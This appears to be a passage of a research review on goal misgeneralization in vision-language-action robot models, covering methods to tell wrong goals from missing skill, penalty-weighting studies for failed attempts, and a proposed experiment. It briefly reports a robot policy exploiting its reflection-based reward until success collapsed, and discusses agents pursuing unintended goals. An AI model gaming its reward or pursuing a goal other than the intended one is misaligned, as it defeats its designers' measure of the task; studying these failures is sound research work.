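A robot can fail the test even if it learned the right goal, because it may not recognize the new object, be able to reach the new position, or understand the new wording. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that success dropped sharply for every model it tested when only the wording changed and the required movement stayed the same.

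Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to separate a wrong goal from a lack of skill. It compares two explanations of a recorded attempt τ:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first explanation averages over rewards R that an agent might be pursuing, and the second averages over fixed policies d that have no goal. The weights η are prior probabilities. If the attempt is more probable under the first explanation but earns little of the true reward, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

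In a small grid, this calculation put the probability of being an agent at 0.9999 for a policy that walked straight to the goal's old location and at 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting position changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it depends on the priors. For robots, the simpler checks are whether another controller can do the task with the same instruction, and whether the robot moves competently toward something else.

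Sometimes there is no right answer to compare an agent's behavior with. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That is an error only if the designers wanted lines, and nothing in the training indicated whether shape or color mattered.

A pass has a different limit, since it covers only the changes that someone tried. A robot that follows the coaster when it is moved 20 cm to the left may not follow it onto a shelf, and may still bring a mug when told to bring a bowl. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) also separates instructions about what to do from instructions about how to do it. In its tests, giving robots how-to instructions during an attempt generally did not improve success, and frequent interventions substantially reduced it.

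### Has anyone isolated the failed attempts?

None of these experiments shows what the failures themselves contributed to the agent's ability to follow a changed goal. The comparisons between PPO and imitation change several things at once, including the number of attempts, the variety of situations and whether there is a reward.

*When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of failed attempts. It starts from GRPO and varies only how strongly training penalizes them. Scaling every penalty to 49% of its full weight on the Hammer task raised success to 77.7%, and scaling to 33% on Handover raised it to 40.6%, both above ordinary GRPO. In the paper's own method, a vision-language model decides where in each failed attempt the penalties should stop. This method reached 81.3% on Hammer and 43.8% on Handover with about the same total penalty. Full penalties on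 whole failures were evidently too strong, and which actions were penalized also mattered. But the experiments kept the same goal throughout and did not compare the weaker penalties with no penalties.

*Reflection-Based Task Adaptation for Self-Improving VLA* (2025) tested a training method with whole parts removed. The full system practices using a reward based on reflection about failures, and it also imitates successes. It succeeded 63.0% of the time. Without the imitation, success rose quickly and then collapsed to zero as the robot exploited the reward. Without the practice, learning leveled off too low. These results support using both, but the test again kept the original goals.

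The effect of failures is hard to test by leaving them out, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds. It also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, which is why Xu and colleagues relabeled such groups. If researchers deleted every failure, the comparison would therefore measure this limitation of GRPO more than the effect of failure.

A better experiment could use an algorithm that can learn from successes alone. One copy of a robot would train on its successful attempts, and a second on the same successes plus its failures, with the same number of updates. A third would train with the success and failure labels swapped, like the wrong-reward control in offline learning. The practice scenes would need both a mug and a bowl, so that a robot could fail by skillfully moving the wrong one. The researchers would then ask for combinations of object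 and place that none of the copies had practiced. If the failures taught only skill, the second copy would drop things less often than the first but choose the wrong object just as often.
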